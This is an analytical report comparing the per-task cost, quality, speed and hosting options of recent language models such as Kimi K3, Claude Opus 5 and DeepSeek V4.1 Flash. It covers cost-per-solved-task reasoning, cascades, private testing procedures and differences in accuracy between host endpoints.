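Whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 costs less per task than Claude Opus 5 depends on Opus 5's effort setting. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, K3 at maximum effort cost $2.00 per task and scored 44. Opus 5 at low effort cost $1.10 and scored 39, so K3 was 82% more expensive but scored five points higher. At medium effort, Opus 5 cost $2.19 and scored 45, so K3 was 9% cheaper for nearly the same score. Compared with Opus 5 at maximum effort, K3 was 66% cheaper and scored seven points lower.

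K3 used 161 million output tokens to complete the whole index, compared with 49 million for Opus 5 at medium effort. Running the index cost $3,658 with K3 and $2,732 with Opus 5, so K3 cost about a third more. K3 is slightly cheaper per task only because of how Artificial Analysis weights the benchmarks.

K3 was not a bargain at low effort either. It scored 30 for $1.15, while Opus 5 at low effort scored 39 for about the same cost.

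Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on maths problems, science questions and two sets of agent tasks, changing only the effort setting. To separate waste from useful extra reasoning, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting. On those tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost on one set of coding tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, although it had already solved them at low effort.

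Higher effort also didn't always solve more tasks. When Sun and colleagues moved Sol from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. They ran each agent task only once per setting, so part of this is chance. Turning reasoning off can also raise the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

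Costs also vary when nothing important has changed. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty maths contest problems, five times each, first with effort set to high and then with the setting left out. High is Sonnet 5's documented default, so the two requests should have been equivalent. But calls cost an average of 8.0 cents with the setting and 7.0 cents without it, with almost the same number of correct answers (139 and 137 out of 150). This is one model on one kind of problem, but the 15% difference is larger than the one between K3 and Sol in July, so small differences in cost per task probably don't deserve much attention.

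Some calls also cost far more than the average. With effort set to high, half of Sonnet 5's calls cost 4.2 cents or less, but the most expensive cost 59 cents. Chen and colleagues sent models the same question repeatedly and found that the amount of reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7. A company can therefore forecast the cost of ten thousand tasks much more accurately than the cost of one.

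### How often does the cheaper model cost more?

Chen and colleagues use the term "price reversal" for cases where the model with the lower list price costs more to use. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, tested eight models on nine sets of questions in maths, science, coding, general knowledge and chat. Two models each came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other two were Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 from China. For each model, they added the input and output prices to get a single list price, ran all the questions, and calculated the cost from the tokens used.

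Chen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight models on nine sets of questions, for a total of 252 comparisons. In 55 of them (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The share ranged from 10.7% on open-ended chat to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam. The revised version of their paper, dated 28 May, used twelve sets of tasks, including agent work, and the share rose to 32% of 336 comparisons.

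In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro ($219.50 versus $7.84), although its list price was about 40% lower. Among models that all reason at length, one example is Gemini 3 Flash, which cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 on the same exam despite a list price 78% lower.

To check what caused the reversals, the researchers recalculated every bill without charging for reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per set of questions fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28, so reasoning tokens explain most of them. According to Moon's account of the revised study, the number of steps and the growing history also contribute in the agent tasks added in May.

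The Chinese models did fairly well in the March version. MiniMax M2.5 had the lowest list price and was also the cheapest in practice on eight of the nine sets. Kimi K2.5 cost less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all nine, and less than GPT-5.2 on eight, but its advantage was smaller than its list price suggested. Its list price was 77% below GPT-5.2's, and its total cost was 45% lower. Compared with Opus 4.6, its list price was 88% lower and its total cost 62% lower. K2.5 also cost nearly eight times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a higher list price. Most of these models are now several versions old, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern, which appeared again with K3 and Sol in July.

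The study's list price ignores cached input, which most buyers of agent work need to consider. A blended price with a realistic share of cached input might have predicted some of the reversals in agent tasks, though it would not have accounted for differences in reasoning.

### The latest figures

Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $3.68 per task and scored 46 on version 5.0.1 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, which uses cache hit rates updated on 26 October. This cost can't be compared with K3's $2.00, because version 5 has different and harder tasks. The faster version of K3.1 Pro cost $4.42, only 20% more, although Moonshot charges twice as much for everything except cached input. If both versions used the same number of tokens, the extra $0.74 equals the normal cost of everything except cached input. The remaining $2.94, about four-fifths of K3.1 Pro's bill, is for cached input,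 which is text the model has already read, even though Moonshot discounts it by 90%. The $10 output price that most comparisons quote affects less than a fifth of the total.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.27 per task at maximum effort and scored 39 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* uses peak prices, so the off-peak cost would be about $0.14, still much more than the $0.03 that V4 Flash cost in the summer. DeepSeek's peak prices are 2.1 to 4.3 times its July prices, depending on the kind of token. Harder tests account for much of the rest of the increase. K3's cost per task rose from $0.86 to $2.00 over the same period, although its token prices did not change.

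V4.1 Flash is still cheap for its score. In a slightly earlier comparison, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, it scored 40 and Grok 4.5 scored 39. Grok cost $1.04 per task, 3.9 times as much as V4.1 Flash. Its blended price was 6.6 times as high, but the gap per task was smaller because V4.1 Flash used more tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November, changed the comparison among the top-scoring models. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on the index and reported that it and GPT-6.2 Sol made up most of the efficient frontier for cost per task, the set of models that no other model beats on both cost and score. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was worse value. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* noted that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for a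 similar index score, but its prices were 2.5 times as high, which more than cancelled the saving.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input, all 20% less than Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). Fable 5.1 cost $10.85 per task, or $4.47 at low effort, on a later version of the index than the one in the table above (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*). With the same number of tokens, Fable 5.2 would cost about $8.70 per task, or $3.60 at low effort. These estimates are rough because a new version seldom uses the same number of tokens as the old one. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%.

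### Time per task

Extra tokens also take time to generate. Artificial Analysis calculates time per task by dividing the output tokens by the model's output speed, then weighting the benchmarks as it does for cost. This leaves out the wait before the first token and the time an agent's tools need to run, so real jobs take longer. In June the leading models ranged from 1.5 minutes per task for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

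Kimi K3 is slow, taking 17.8 minutes per task at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5 at medium effort took 5.1 minutes for almost the same score and cost. K3 wrote more tokens and wrote them more slowly, at 38 per second compared with 57 for Opus 5. On the long office tasks of AA-Briefcase, K3 averaged 56.4 minutes, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5.

K3.1 Pro took 38.6 minutes per task on version 5.0.1 of the index, and its faster version took 16.3 minutes. The faster version saves 22 minutes per task for an extra $0.74, or about $2 per hour saved. That is cheap if an employee is waiting for the result, but wasted if the job runs overnight.

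## How can quality and cost be weighed together?

A model that costs a tenth as much per task but fails twice as often may save or waste money, depending on how much each failure costs the buyer.

### Index points per dollar

One popular shortcut is to divide price by score. Live in the Future's July blog post *Kimi K3 Delivers 95% of Fable 5's Intelligence* divides blended prices by Intelligence Index scores, which gives $0.041 per point for Kimi K3, $0.128 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.025 for Grok 4.5.

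A point doesn't always represent the same improvement, though. On a test scored from 0 to 100, going from 50 to 55 removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90 to 95 removes half. The scale's starting point is also arbitrary, and moving it can change which model ranks higher. In Artificial Analysis' July results, K3 got 61 index points per dollar of cost per task and GPT-5.6 Sol got 57. Subtracting 40 from every score would reverse the order, with K3 at 18.1 and Sol at 18.3.

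Scores also vary much less than costs. The July scores ran from 44 to 60 and the costs from $0.04 to $2.75 per task, so ranking models by points per dollar is almost the same as ranking them from cheapest to most expensive. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 1,100 points per dollar and Fable 5 got 22. A useless model that scored 5 and cost $0.0001 per task would rank first, with 50,000.

The blog post also calculates that moving from K3 to Fable 5 adds three points for an extra $5.39 per million tokens. That is $1.80 per point, or 44 times K3's average cost per point. This figure is more useful because it describes a choice a buyer might face, though the buyer still has to judge whether three points are worth $5.39 per million tokens.

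### The efficient frontier

The efficient frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, lets a buyer rule out some models without deciding how much money an extra point is worth. A buyer who considers only cost and score has no reason to choose a model if another costs less and scores at least as well.

It can be found by listing the models from cheapest to most expensive per task and keeping each one that scores higher than all those before it. In July's results, this keeps DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and drops Muse Spark 1.1, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 is dropped because Luna had the same score and cost a third less. A model with several effort settings has an entry for each, and some may be kept while others are dropped.

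The frontier changes quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) plots it for November 2025 using GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Open-weight models made up much of its cheap and middle sections, and closed models mostly made up its most accurate end. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026), nine of the 13 models on the frontier of index score against price had open weights, and the ten best open-weight models were all Chinese. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models made up most of the frontier for cost per task.

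Being on the frontier is a fairly weak reason to choose a model. K3 was on it in July, but a buyer who randomly sent 14% of tasks to Grok 4.5 and the rest to Sol would have paid the same average of $0.94 per task and scored about 58, one point more than K3. Small gaps between models may also be noise, and a lucky run by one model can push another off the frontier.

The frontier also doesn't show which of the models on it a buyer should choose, such as the very cheap V4 Pro or the much stronger Fable 5. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) make this objection in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* and propose putting a dollar value on everything the buyer cares about, including mistakes and waiting time.

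### Cost per solved task

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a model that succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 attempts. They suggest adding the cost of checking each attempt, which gives

cost per solved task = (cost per attempt + cost of checking an attempt) ÷ success rate.

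Here is an invented example with a cheap model, A, and an expensive one, B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.04 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per solved task, free checking | $0.10 | $1.25 |
| Cost per solved task, $0.92 per check | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Cost per solved task, $5 per check | $12.60 | $7.50 |

If checking is free, B costs more than twelve times as much as A. If each check takes $5 of a person's time, B is cheaper, because A needs 2.5 checks per solved task and B needs only 1.25. Checking alone then costs $12.50 per solved task for A and $6.25 for B.

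The two models cost the same per successful attempt when checking each attempt costs $0.92, because (0.04 + 0.92) ÷ 0.4 and (1 + 0.92) ÷ 0.8 both equal $2.40. At a wage of $60 an hour, $0.92 pays for about 55 seconds of checking. Model A therefore suits work that a computer can check, such as code with good automatic tests, and model B suits work that a person needs longer than that to check.

Automatic checks cost money too. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents worked on Terminal-Bench tasks while a critic model reviewed the results and sent them back for revision. With one round of review, the agents solved 62.7% of tasks at $0.47 per attempt. With two rounds, they solved 65.6% at $0.61. The cost per solved task rose from $0.75 to $0.93, and each extra solved task cost nearly $5. The effect differed widely between the Chinese models. The second round raised Qwen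 3.7 Max's solve rate from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi K2.7 Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

If checking answers is free, the formula has the same weakness as points per dollar, and it can favour random guessing even though guesses are useful only to someone who can already recognise the right answer. Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA-Diamond it cost $0.0002 per correct answer, compared with $8.07 for the best model answering normally, which includes paying a human expert wherever that was cheaper.

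### Counting failed attempts

The cost per attempt has to include failed attempts, which tend to cost more than successful ones. *CURA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports an average of $0.085 for a solved task and $0.312 for a failed one. An agent with those costs and an 80% success rate would spend about $0.16 per solved task, nearly twice the average cost of a successful run. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. The gap was smaller in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), where failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones, though they took four times as long.

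The buyer also has to decide what counts as solved. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write software and prove mathematically that it met its specifications. The cheaper agents cost less per specification proved, but a repository with every specification proved cost $106 with the expensive agent and between $182 and $464 with the others. A buyer who can't use a partly proved program would therefore have spent the least with the expensive agent.

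### Tasks the cheap model never solves

Retries often aren't independent, because a model that gets a question wrong may get it wrong every time. Zellinger and Thomson consider the reasoning behind cost-of-pass flawed for this reason. Attempts are independent in the way cost-of-pass requires only if each one is on a new question.

Suppose model A always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60. Trying each task once costs $4 in total, which is still $0.10 per solved task. Each later round of retrying the 60 unsolved tasks costs another $2.40 and solves nothing. The $0.10 is a correct average for the tasks A can solve, but it isn't the cost of completing all 100.

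If a person completes each failed task for $30, A costs an average of $18.04 per task ($0.04 plus 60% of $30) and B costs $7.00 ($1.00 plus 20% of $30). B costs $0.96 more per attempt but fails 40 percentage points less often, so it is less expensive overall whenever a failure costs more than $2.40 ($0.96 ÷ 0.4).

In Amazon's private software test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.7 percentage points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On similar work, each extra dollar per attempt for Opus is worth spending if a failure costs more than about $3.75 ($1 ÷ 0.267).

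To account for questions a model can't solve, Erol and colleagues calculate the cost of each question separately and use a human expert wherever that is cheaper. In their early 2025 results, DeepSeek-R1 was the cheapest of ten models on a set of competition maths problems, at $0.21 per problem, while GPT-4o cost $0.96. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 cost $14.57 per question and OpenAI's o1 cost $8.07, although o1's output tokens were 27 times as expensive. Most of these costs are the expert's pay, so R1 presumably left the expert more questions to answer.

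### Mistakes nobody notices

A wrong answer that passes the check can cost far more than a retry. Suppose the check is free but catches only nine out of ten wrong answers. Out of 100 attempts by model A, the buyer accepts 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 13% of the accepted answers are wrong. With model B, the buyer accepts 80 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 2.4% are wrong. If each undetected mistake costs $100, an accepted answer costs $13.13 on average with A and $3.66 with B. B is cheaper once a mistake costs more than about $11.

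Putting a price on a mistake is the hard part. Zellinger and Thomson show how it might work for medical diagnosis. They take about $500,000 as the average malpractice payout and estimate that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a justified lawsuit, which gives about $333 per error. This figure is surely too low, because it leaves out harm to patients who never sue.

They conclude that companies automating skilled work should usually buy the most powerful model, because tokens cost so little compared with errors. Their evidence comes from 2025 models answering maths questions at roughly one to ten cents each. Agents now cost several dollars per task, so the token cost deserves more attention than it did then, although a mistake in a long office job probably costs more too.

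The same calculation can include waiting time. In the autumn, Kimi K3 took 12.7 minutes longer per task than Claude Opus 5 at medium effort. If someone who earns $60 an hour is idle during that time, the delay costs $12.70 per task, several times the price of the tokens.

### Trying the cheap model first

A buyer can also use both models in a cascade, where the cheap model, A, tries every task and the expensive one, B, gets only the tasks A fails. If checking the answers is free and always accurate, the pair costs $0.04 + 60% × $1.00 = $0.64 per task. If B solves 80% of the tasks that A fails, the pair solves 40% + 60% × 80% = 88% of all tasks. B alone costs $1.00 per task and solves 80%.

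The 88% is probably too high, because if one model fails a task, another is more likely to fail it too. Suppose B can solve everything that A solves. Of the 60% of tasks that A fails, B then solves only two-thirds, or 40% of all tasks. The cascade solves 80% in total, the same as B alone, so it still saves 36% of the money but no longer improves the results.

Several studies find that models tend to fail on the same problems. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, which would almost never happen if their failures were independent. No cascade, vote or other way of choosing among their answers can solve those problems. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among more accurate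 models and among models from the same developer, so a buyer might gain a little by pairing models from different companies.

Taking the majority answer from several models doesn't replace a real check either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

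A cascade also needs cheap checks. At $5 per check, the A-then-B cascade costs $9.82 per solved task even if the models fail independently, while B alone costs $7.50. The break-even price per check is again $0.92, because the cascade's cost per solved task lies between A's and B's. Zellinger and Thomson instead had the small model judge its own answers. For most pairs of models, the big model alone was better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed poorly overall but was good at recognising when it was wrong.

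Another approach is to use a program called a router, which chooses a model for each task before any model has tried it. In a hypothetical example from Live in the Future's blog post, a company cuts its bill by 64% by sending 92% of its work to K3 and 8% to Fable 5. This assumes the router can identify the 8% that needs Fable 5. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five sets of questions. The top five methods were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other, and the best fell 10 to 30 points short of a perfect router. The researchers think routers mostly learn which model is better in general and can't tell from a question which model will get it right. In Josef Chen's tests, a perfect choice among 15 models would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model, while a trained router gained about half a point.

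This seems to favour cascades, which choose a model after seeing an attempt. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, a September research preview, has models draft, criticise and revise code, and uses stronger models when needed. GitHub reported that in its own tests the system matched or beat Claude Opus 5 at a lower estimated cost. In October, Artificial Analysis scored the released version, Copilot Fusion, two points below Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, at half the cost per task. Copilot Fusion combines models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the cheap model in such a system doesn't have to be Chinese.

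Other published savings are hard to compare. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) found that every method beat at least one rival in its developers' own tests, but that the tests used different measures, sets of models and ways of counting cost.

### Testing models on your own work

Public scores are based on other people's tasks, and the cost of a failure depends on the buyer, so a small private test is often more useful than another leaderboard. For *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) ran such a test on their own engineering work and offer it as a template. The procedure below draws on theirs and on *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), which ran each of 40 tasks three times.

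1. Collect 50 to 100 real tasks from recent work, in their usual proportions, and write down what counts as solved before running anything. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and with 100 it is about 8. That is enough to separate a 40% model from an 80% one. Telling 80% from 85% reliably could take about 900 tasks per model, though fewer if both models do the same tasks.

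2. Choose the models and the effort settings, and treat each combination as a separate candidate. Set the effort explicitly instead of relying on the default. Give every candidate the same instructions, tools, time limit and token budget.

3. Run each task three times. GitHub found that results on Terminal-Bench vary from run to run, so a single run can mislead. The repeats also show whether retrying works. If a model succeeds 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, it should fail all three attempts on about 22% of tasks. If it does so on 50%, there are many tasks it can't do, and the simple formula will be too optimistic.

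4. Record the new input, cached input and output tokens of every attempt, including the reasoning, and the time it took. Count an attempt that runs out of time as a failure, and keep its cost. Repeat an attempt only if something outside the model broke, such as the network, and note how often that happened.

5. Grade blind. Remove the models' names, shuffle the results, and give them to someone who doesn't know which model produced which. Check the work itself and ignore the agent's own report of success. Time the grader, because those minutes are the checking cost. Have a second person regrade a sample to estimate how many errors the first one misses.

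6. For each candidate, work out the success rate, the average cost of an attempt and the cost per solved task, then add the buyer's own price for a failure. Compare candidates task by task. To see how much of a difference is luck, draw a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference a few thousand times. If the sign keeps changing, the test hasn't found a winner.

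7. Write down the date, the exact model versions, the host and the prices. When a price changes, the recorded tokens are enough to recalculate the costs. When a model changes, run the test again.

Buyers who can't put a price on a failure can instead set a minimum success rate and take the cheapest option that meets it. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) builds a purchasing system on this rule. The system keeps a little-tested provider eligible until the evidence shows that its quality is too low. The paper recommends this approach for large volumes of similar work that a computer can grade. A buyer with only 50 tasks should be stricter and require the low end of the margin of error to meet the minimum. With a minimum of 70%, a model that solves 40 of 50 tasks would narrowly fail, because its true rate could be as low as 69%.

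## Does it matter who hosts the model?

A buyer who chooses an open-weight model also chooses a host, and hosts of the same model differ a lot. In late November 2026, 24 companies sold Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through 28 endpoints. An endpoint is the address a customer's program sends requests to, and some hosts run both a standard endpoint and a faster, more expensive one. The table shows seven of the 28 endpoints, using data from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Accuracy is the endpoint's score as a percentage of the model's score when Artificial Analysis runs it on its own machines.

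| Endpoint | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Accuracy | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse Computing | $0.45 | 23.7 | 96% | 0.9% |
| Bitdeer AI | $2.22 | 6.6 | 98% | 0.0% |
| Supernova | $2.22 | 11.3 | 99% | 0.0% |
| DeepInfra | $2.39 | 26.7 | 96% | 1.0% |
| Baseten, fast | $9.52 | 6.6 | 98% | 18.9% |
| Supernova, fast | $9.85 | 5.6 | 99% | 0.0% |
| Most expensive endpoint | $34.52 | 13.7 | 67% | 1.1% |

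The most expensive endpoint was also the least accurate. It cost 77 times as much per task as the cheapest, although blended prices differed by a factor of only 21. Some hosts probably give little or no discount on cached input, which makes up a larger share of an agent's bill than of the blended price.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August. The firm downloads a model's official weights, runs them with the developer's recommended settings, and gives each host the same three tests. The first has 500 tasks in which the model must call tools correctly. The second has 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and the third has 25 questions about document sets of about 100,000 tokens. Version 1.1, in use by November, corrected the answers to two of the document questions and raised the number of runs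 on that test from 10 to 25, according to *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*.

For each test, the firm divides the host's score by the score of its own copy, then averages the three ratios. This average can hide a serious fault in one area. In August, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 22% on tool calling, which is 59% of the 37% scored by the firm's own copy. A host with that fault that matched the firm's copy on the other two tests would still get (59 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3 = 86%, which understates the problem for someone running an agent.

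Most hosts score well on accuracy. Of the 25 GLM-5.3 endpoints with an accuracy score, 22 scored between 95% and 99%, and the other three scored 77%, 73% and 67%. The 11 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored between 95% and 101%, though a score above 100% is most likely luck. Price did not predict which endpoints scored poorly. The three weak GLM-5.3 endpoints cost $4.53, $7.39 and $34.52 per task, while the cheapest endpoint scored 96%. Hosts may have fixed or introduced faults since the tests.

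### Why accuracy drops

Output limits can reduce scores the most, because a low limit can cut the model off before it finishes reasoning and gives an answer. In August, the GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference or less on the hard exam questions. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints also reasoned far less than the reference at the same effort setting. The lowest-scoring endpoints for these two models wrote about half as many tokens as the reference, so a buyer who compared only the bills might have thought they were a better deal.

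Hosts can also store the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 with 8 bits for most weights. A 4-bit copy takes about half the space but rounds each number more coarsely. Both of Supernova's endpoints use 4-bit numbers and still scored 99%, so the rounding doesn't have to lower scores much, at least on these tests. Kimi K3's original format is 4-bit. Moonshot trained it with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, according to NVIDIA's description of the model.

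Some hosts shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens, but Databricks limited it to 205,000. One GLM-5.3 endpoint allowed only 164,000 and still scored 97%, because the longest questions in the index are shorter than that. An agent whose history grows past 164,000 tokens would have to drop or summarise some of it, and the index doesn't measure how that affects its performance.

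Tool calls can fail because of the host's software. A model writes each call as text in a set format, which the software has to recognise and convert into a proper request. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM, a popular program for running models. It advises using copies of K2 with an updated chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model expects. Some hosts don't offer tool calls at all. According to OpenRouter's page for Kimi K3, *MoonshotAI*, 17 of the 19 hosts selling the model there accepted tool calls in late November.

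### Moonshot's own checks

Moonshot's first checker for other hosts of Kimi K2 tested only how they handled the model's tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the checker sends a host a fixed set of conversations and compares the results with Moonshot's own, including whether the model stopped to call a tool and what the call contained.

Moonshot built a broader checker after users of a later model, K2 Thinking, reported odd test results. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these results to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token. Moonshot's own API now enforces fixed values for these settings. Further tests showed widespread differences between Moonshot's API and those of other hosts.

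Moonshot published the new checker, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with K2.6 in April 2026. It first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then runs two tests with images, one with long maths problems, one with tool calls and one with coding jobs, though Moonshot hasn't released the code for the coding test. The maths problems are included because long answers expose rounding errors and faults in the stored text that short answers hide. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each.

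Moonshot also lets hosts try new models before release and plans a public leaderboard. This may help explain why Kimi K3's hosts are so close together. K3's 4-bit format probably helps too, since hosts have less reason to compress it further. Moonshot has a commercial interest in how its rivals look on such a leaderboard, so the independent index is a useful check. On that index, Moonshot's own K3 endpoint scored 100% for accuracy, but it was the slowest of the 11 to begin its answer, at 48 seconds, and 8.8% of requests to it failed.

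### Licences and prices

Kimi K3's licence gives Moonshot some control over who sells the model, because hosts with more than $20 million in revenue need its agreement. The threshold counts all the revenue of a host and its affiliates, not just revenue from K3. Moonshot's published licence lets companies use K3 internally without an agreement. The technology blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. According to the blog, Moonshot probably gets a share of the revenue. Earlier Kimi licences required only that very large products display the model's name.

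Most of K3's first seven hosts on OpenRouter charged exactly Moonshot's price, which fits the idea that the licence holds prices up. The older K2.6 allows a comparison because it came out before Moonshot added the new clause. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, an unofficial price tracker, lists 22 hosts. Seven matched Moonshot's price exactly, 11 charged less and three charged more, with the cheapest 22% below Moonshot. Many hosts evidently copy the developer's price even without a contract, but more undercut it.

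By late November, K3's hosts were also competing on price. Ten of the 28 endpoints on OpenRouter still charged $3 for input and $15 for output. Nine others charged between $0.15 and $0.45 for input and handled about 59% of K3's tokens on OpenRouter. The endpoint with the largest share, 14%, charged $0.28 for input, $0.13 for cached input and $9.60 for output. The agent step from the earlier examples, which is mostly cached input, would cost about 2.3 cents at that endpoint, compared with 5.9 cents at Moonshot's prices. Moonshot had released the better and cheaper K3.1 Pro by then, which may have pushed K3's hosts to cut prices.

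Prices for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose MIT licence has no such clause, differ less than might be expected. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists blended prices from $0.07 to $0.37 per million tokens, and the highest is for a fast version. A licence that allows free resale doesn't guarantee large discounts, perhaps because DeepSeek's own price leaves little room for them.

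Customers can pay very different amounts at hosts with the same list prices. Among the ten K3 endpoints at $3 and $15, customers paid an average of $0.45 per million input tokens at one and $2.22 at another, because the first served 95% of the input from its cache and the second only 29%. An agent that switches hosts between steps also loses its cache, so long jobs should usually stay with one host.

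The K3 agreement creates a legal risk for American hosts and their customers. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that US courts would let the government ban the mere use of downloaded weights. A contract with Moonshot is easier to ban. If the US put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts would probably have to stop selling K3.

### Running a model on your own machines

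Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Artificial Analysis ran its reference copy on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. That leaves about 0.7 terabytes of working space, mostly for conversations in progress. Eight of the older B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes, slightly too little for the weights alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, so it should need a similar server.

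Whether this saves money depends mainly on how busy the server is. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, which buyers should replace with a real quote, the eight-chip server costs 8 × $5 × 720 hours = $28,800 a month, busy or idle. The number of agent steps needed each month to break even is that rent divided by the API cost of one step. The table uses the developers' own prices (off-peak for DeepSeek) and the chips that Artificial Analysis used.

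| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 B300 | 4 GB200 |
| Rent per month | $28,800 | $14,400 |
| API cost of one agent step | $0.039 | $0.0016 |
| Steps per month to break even | 740,000 | 8.8 million |
| Steps per minute, day and night | 17 | 204 |

If each employee's agents take 500 steps a day for 22 working days, they use about $430 worth of K3.1 Pro a month, so renting a server would break even at about 67 employees. Adding a spare server and $15,000 a month for staff would raise the total to $72,600 and the break-even to about 170 employees. If the employees all work the same eight hours, the server has to handle ten times the steps per minute in the table. Few companies would save money by running V4.1 Flash themselves. It needs half as many chips, but DeepSeek's price per step is so low that the server would have to generate about 3,400 tokens per second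 around the clock to break even.

A company that runs its own model has to test for the faults described above itself, including wrong settings and broken tool calls. The choice of hardware is widening, though. Dell's model catalogue lists one of its B300 servers as compatible with Moonshot AI's K3, and TechNode reported that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips.

### What a Western host changes for data protection

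If a Western company hosts the model, the customer's text goes to that company's computers instead of the Chinese developer's. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send anything back to the developer by themselves. Western hosting may be enough for a customer whose main worry is sending confidential text to China.

The host can still read the text, and its contract determines how long it keeps the text and whether it can use it for anything else. European customers remain responsible for personal data under EU law, and if the host is in the US, they also need to know whether they may send the data there. In late November, OpenRouter couldn't keep K3 requests within the EU. It chooses a host by price and speed unless the customer names or excludes particular ones, so a customer who needs a Western host has to specify that.

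Changing the host doesn't change what the model learned in training. If a developer trained a model to avoid certain political topics, it will generally avoid them on an American server too.

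## What does a parameter count say about capability?

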